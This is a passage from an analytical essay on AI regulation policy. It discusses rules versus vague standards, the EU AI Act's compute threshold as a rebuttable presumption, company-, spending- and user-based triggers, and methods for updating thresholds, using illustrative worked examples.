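A court or regulator could avoid much of the unfairness by separating the duty from the penalty. In the first ten-day case, it could rule that providers must report such illnesses, without imposing a fine. It could then fine any provider that ignored the ruling. This would be fair on both accounts of vagueness, because nobody would be fined for failing to discover a boundary that was hidden or did not exist. The AI Act leaves room for this approach with general-purpose models, since the Commission "may" impose fines but does not have to.

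One objection is that companies would take more risks if borderline violations went unpunished. Whether they would depends on how the chance of a penalty changes at each level of care. Suppose that, in the worked example, fining only clear violations reduced the chance of a penalty from 60 to 40 percent for a firm spending €1 million on care, from 30 to 5 percent for one spending €2 million, and from 5 to 1 percent for one spending €3 million. The firm's total costs would then be €5 million, €2.5 million and €3.1 million, so it would spend €2 million, the amount lawmakers want. But if a more lenient court reduced the chance of a penalty to 10 percent for a firm spending €1 million, that firm's total cost would be €2 million, and it would take too little care.

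## When should a rule use a number and when a vague word?

A court that fines only clear violations is dealing with the vagueness of a word the legislature chose. The legislature could have chosen a number instead. Which works better depends largely on how often someone will have to decide whether the rule applies, and who that will be.

### Paying before or after

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the best-known economic analysis of this choice. It distinguishes rules, which lawmakers spell out in advance, from standards, whose details a judge or official fills in after someone has acted. Rules usually take more work to create, because lawmakers have to study cases that have not happened yet, while standards usually take more work to use, because each company, and a court if there is a dispute, has to work out what the standard requires.

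A numerical threshold is a better investment the more often similar cases arise. Suppose a legislature would spend €5 million on studies and consultations to choose a good number, but only €0.5 million to enact a vague phrase. Suppose also that each application of the law costs €20,000 in lawyers' and officials' time with the number and €200,000 with the phrase. The number then saves €180,000 per case and recovers the extra €4.5 million after 25 cases. If thousands of employers face the same question about hiring software every year, the number pays for itself almost at once.

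Frontier AI has far fewer cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. If ten developers each trained one relevant model a year, a numerical threshold would take two and a half years to repay its cost, and it might be out of date by then. If lawmakers had to repeat the studies every two years, the vague phrase would be cheaper.

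But these developers also have an unusually strong need to know their duties in advance, which favours a number. A frontier model can cost billions of dollars, and nobody can undo a training run after an official decides that it needed stricter security. As Kaplow points out, people are more likely to obey a law if they can find out beforehand, at little expense, what it requires. In the example, using the phrase saves less than €1 million over the two years. A single developer that misread it and had to delay a release would probably lose more than that.

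The small number of developers also makes a compromise possible. A regulator that supervises ten companies can tell each of them, before training starts, how it would apply a vague standard to the planned model, which it could not do for thousands of employers. But newcomers cannot learn from private answers, and outsiders cannot check whether the regulator treats similar companies alike. Publishing the answers would help, though a large enough collection of them would start to work like a rule.

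Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when lawmakers supply the detail. A rule can be as simple as a single compute threshold, or it can set different thresholds for different kinds of model, as President Biden's executive order did by setting a separate one for models trained on biological data. Critics often object that numerical thresholds include harmless cases and miss dangerous ones. That is mainly an objection to simple rules, and a more detailed rule might answer it.

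### What deliberate vagueness is good for

Lawmakers and courts sometimes choose a vague phrase on purpose. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional, and in 1955 it ordered desegregation "with all deliberate speed". The justices could not know how long the process would take, even in a willing school district. Lanius argues that the vague phrase spared them from working out a timetable and left the decision to people who would know more about each district.

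Asgeirsson (2012), in *Vagueness, legal content, and legal interpretation*, divides Endicott's broader case for vague laws into two claims. The first is that vague laws sometimes work better than precise ones, and the second is that lawmakers can regulate some conduct, such as child neglect, only by using vague words. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has also argued that a vague standard can guide people by making them think about what their situation requires. A developer with a fixed list of tests can stop once it has run them, but one that must take "reasonable" precautions has to consider what its own model could do.

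Sorensen replies that the benefits credited to vagueness come from other features of these words. Asgeirsson accepts much of this reply in the case of "neglect". The word is useful because it covers many different ways to fail a child, involving food, medical care, supervision and much else, which nobody can measure in a common unit. He grants that any word this broad will have borderline cases, but they are a side effect of its breadth and do nothing to protect children.

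The same is true of "serious harm" in the AI Act. Lawmakers needed a term that covers harms as different as burns, blindness and psychosis, including harms that no AI system had yet caused. The ten-day illness is a borderline case, but having borderline cases does not help the term cover these other harms.

The value of delegation is harder to explain away. Sorensen argues that delegating a question makes sense only if the delegate is better placed to find the answer, and nobody can find the answer in a true borderline case. He thinks delegation is useful only in cases that look borderline until a judge gathers more facts. Asgeirsson replies, and Lanius agrees, that a judge may be better placed to decide a case even if there is no answer to find. The judge has the parties in front of her and needs to settle only one dispute, while the legislature would have to anticipate all of them.

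This seems right, but the success of delegation also depends on whether the delegates share the lawmakers' aims. Many Southern school districts used "all deliberate speed" as an excuse to remain segregated for more than a decade, and the Supreme Court abandoned the phrase in 1969. An AI developer that applies a vague standard to its own model has a similar opportunity to delay.

Lawmakers can also delegate without using a vague word. The EU empowered the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold, so it is always an exact number, but people with more information can revise it later. With a vague word, nobody has to choose a line until a case arises. This is useful for injuries, which vary enormously and which providers report after they happen. It is much less useful to a developer planning a training run. Asgeirsson similarly concludes that vague laws are sometimes the better choice, but that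 people should not overestimate the value of their vagueness.

### Ten models under three designs

Any threshold for dangerous models can include a safe model or miss a dangerous one. Suppose a regulator wants to impose extra duties on all the dangerous models in the table below and no others. Nobody can observe directly whether a model is dangerous, but developers can run tests.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Is it dangerous? | What would tests show? |
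|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Danger |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Unclear |
| C | 8 × 10^25 | Yes | Unclear |
| D | 5 × 10^25 | No | Safe |
| E | 3 × 10^25 | No | Unclear |
| F | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Safe |
| G | 9 × 10^24 | Yes | Danger |
| H | 6 × 10^24 | Yes | Unclear |
| I | 3 × 10^24 | No | Safe |
| J | 10^24 | No | Safe |

One design uses a number alone and covers every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Another uses a standard alone, covering "dangerous" models and leaving developers to judge their own. The assumption here is that developers treat unclear results as safe, since this spares them the duties. The third design uses the number as a rebuttable presumption, as the EU does. The duties apply to a model above the threshold unless tests show that it is safe, and the regulator designates a model below the threshold as covered if tests show that it is dangerous.

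| Design | Models covered | Safe models included | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | A, B, C, D, E, F | 3 (D, E, F) | 2 (G, H) |
| Standard alone | A, G | 0 | 3 (B, C, H) |
| Rebuttable presumption | A, B, C, E, G | 1 (E) | 1 (H) |

If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as including a safe one, the number alone scores 23, the standard 30 and the presumption 11, where lower is better. The presumption scores 11 only if the regulator finds out about G. Otherwise it misses two dangerous models, as the number alone does, and scores 21.

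The standard does badly here only because developers resolve every doubt in their own favour. If the law required them to treat unclear results as dangerous, the standard would cover A, B, C, E, G and H. It would then include one safe model and miss no dangerous ones, which is better than the presumption. But developers would have to test all ten models, even J. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many startups and require thousands of evaluations of models that nobody expects to be dangerous.

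Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that any rule that depends directly on dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. If G's developer had run no tests, it could have claimed not to know that the standard applied. The presumption reverses this incentive for models above the line, because developers need good test results to escape the duties. The incentive to avoid testing remains below the line, so the EU's power of designation may work least well for the models that regulators most need to find.

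On this comparison, a number works best when it mainly determines who has to resolve doubt about a model, as in the EU. Even a crude number can do this reasonably well, because mistakes in setting it are easier to correct than under a rule that uses the number alone.

Counting mistakes this way requires assuming that every model is plainly dangerous or plainly safe, and that unclear results come from weak tests. If H were instead a borderline case of "dangerous", an epistemicist would say that the table has a correct total of mistakes but nobody can know it. On the indeterminacy account, whether missing H was a mistake would itself be indeterminate.

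### Moving, sloping and protective lines

A relative threshold like the one Kumar and Manning considered, which covers every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, would include A, B, C and D. Only one of these is safe, compared with three of the models the fixed number covers, but the relative threshold would still miss G and H. Its weakness is that existing models can lose coverage when a competitor trains a bigger one. If someone trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the rule would no longer cover C, though it would be just as dangerous.

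Graduated duties avoid the sudden jump at a threshold that Kolber objects to. Suppose a developer had to pay for 100 hours of outside testing for every 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Model F would need 1,500 hours, G 900 and J 100. No model would fall entirely outside the rule, but many would get the wrong amount of testing. The safe model D would get 5,000 hours, while the dangerous model H would get only 600.

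A safe harbour protects anyone who meets a clear condition from an otherwise vague rule. For example, lawmakers could adopt the strict version of the standard, in which unclear results count as dangerous, but exempt all models below 5 × 10^24 FLOP. In the invented set, this would spare the developers of I and J from testing without adding any mistakes. But better algorithms might make a model of I's size dangerous, and the regulator could not act without breaking its promise to small developers. If the law let the regulator make exceptions, small developers would lose much of the certainty the harbour was meant to give them.

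Safe harbours can also specify what counts as enough care. A law could require "reasonable" precautions and treat any developer that completes a published list of tests as having taken them. This would reduce the overcaution that uncertain penalties can produce. But developers would have much less reason to do anything not on the list, which is a problem if the list goes out of date as quickly as AI tests usually do.

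### Counting money or users

All these designs could use a measure other than compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also consider hybrid triggers. For example, a law could cover all the risky activities of any company that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP.

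A company-based rule would cover some models that a compute threshold misses. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in programming and mathematics, but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. In the invented set, if A's developer had also built G and H, a company-based rule could cover all three. It could also deal with dangers that no single model creates, such as careless protection of a valuable algorithm, or hundreds of small models working together. Officials would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company's duties would be the same either way.

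The sample law sets an exact dollar threshold, but it counts work on models intended to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks", which is vague. A company that spent $1.05 billion on AI, including $100 million on a system that recommends videos, would reach the $1 billion threshold only if at least half of that $100 million counted. The same problem arises with training compute, though it would matter less often here if few companies spent close to $1 billion.

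A company could try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the tests of common control in banking law, and that the trick would be obvious in such a small industry. A rule for the biggest spenders will also miss companies far behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously and admit that they have no very good answer to it.

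As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies, but a fixed spending threshold does not. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, therefore came to require both 10^26 operations and at least $100 million in computing costs for a model to be covered. California's current law, SB 53, reserves its main duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to check, but it doesn't reliably indicate danger, because a company with wealthy investors can train a powerful model before it has sold anything.

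Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) suggest counting users. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, they define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. Their main concern is bias. If millions of people used a model of ordinary ability that slanted its answers on a political question, it could gradually shift public opinion. They consider such risks less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but almost certainly already occurring.

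Under the proposal, providers would report each month how many people sent a model more than a certain number of requests. The regulator would add up the reports from every company that offers the model and compare the total with a threshold, probably in the millions. Someone has to decide how many requests make a person a user. Suppose the threshold is 2 million users. If 3 million people sent a model at least one request last month, but only 1.8 million sent more than five, the model is above the threshold under the first definition but not the second.

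The count can also miss people. A business that connects its app to a model through an API (a link between two programs) may appear in the model provider's records as a single user, even if the app has a million customers. Röttger and colleagues would require the app's provider to report too. They expect the resulting double counting to have a negligible effect.

Reach would be a poor replacement for compute because nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release, which is too late for dangers that a regulator wants to prevent beforehand. The AI Act uses reach to supplement compute. The Commission must consider reach when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, and must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

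There is little public data on how many people use each model, so Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before choosing the thresholds. This is sensible because it avoids picking a number without evidence, but the right number will still change.

### Keeping a number up to date

The EU currently updates its threshold by delegated act, which lets the Commission respond to whatever has changed. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object before a new figure takes effect, so developers get some notice. But Erben and colleagues say that large training runs typically take two to six months, so a developer could start a run when one threshold applies and finish it when another does. Developers also cannot predict whether or when the Commission will act.

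If reviews are scheduled, developers know when a threshold might change but not what the new one will be. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold annually, each review would have to allow for it to roughly double before the next. The regulator could help developers plan by publishing a non-binding forecast of future thresholds. But developers who know the review dates can time their training runs and disclosures to suit the schedule.

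An automatic rule for raising a compute threshold needs no decision from an official. The law could, for example, double the threshold every six months. Developers would then know the figure years ahead, but it would depend on a forecast. A threshold of 10^25 operations would reach 1.6 × 10^26 after two years. If the largest training runs had grown only threefold a year, a threshold that kept pace with them would be 9 × 10^25, and the law would have exempted models that lawmakers wanted to cover.

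A threshold tied to the largest training run so far needs no forecast, and it never falls, because the record can only rise. A model below the threshold will therefore stay below it unless its developer trains it further. The uncertainty is mostly about how long a developer's duties will last for a model above the threshold, since they may end when a competitor sets a new record.

Erben and colleagues warn that this method would encourage leading companies to disclose their compute strategically. In the invented set, if A's developer kept its total secret, B would be the largest known run and the line would drop from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25. E would then be above the line, so a smaller competitor with a safe model would face duties because the leader withheld its total. The method may also fail to account for gains from more efficient algorithms.

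Erben and colleagues tentatively favour continuous assessment by a dedicated expert body. The body could react quickly to a breakthrough, but its changes might impose unexpected duties on providers. A minimum period between changes would make this less likely, and an emergency procedure could allow exceptions. However, "emergency" is another vague threshold, and someone would have to decide what meets it.

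Lawmakers could remove most of the surprise under any of these methods by holding each training run to the threshold in force when it began. This does no harm when the threshold rises, because developers could still choose the new, more lenient figure. It is riskier when the threshold falls. A regulator that lowered the figure because smaller models had become dangerous could not apply it to models already in training, which might be the ones that prompted the change.
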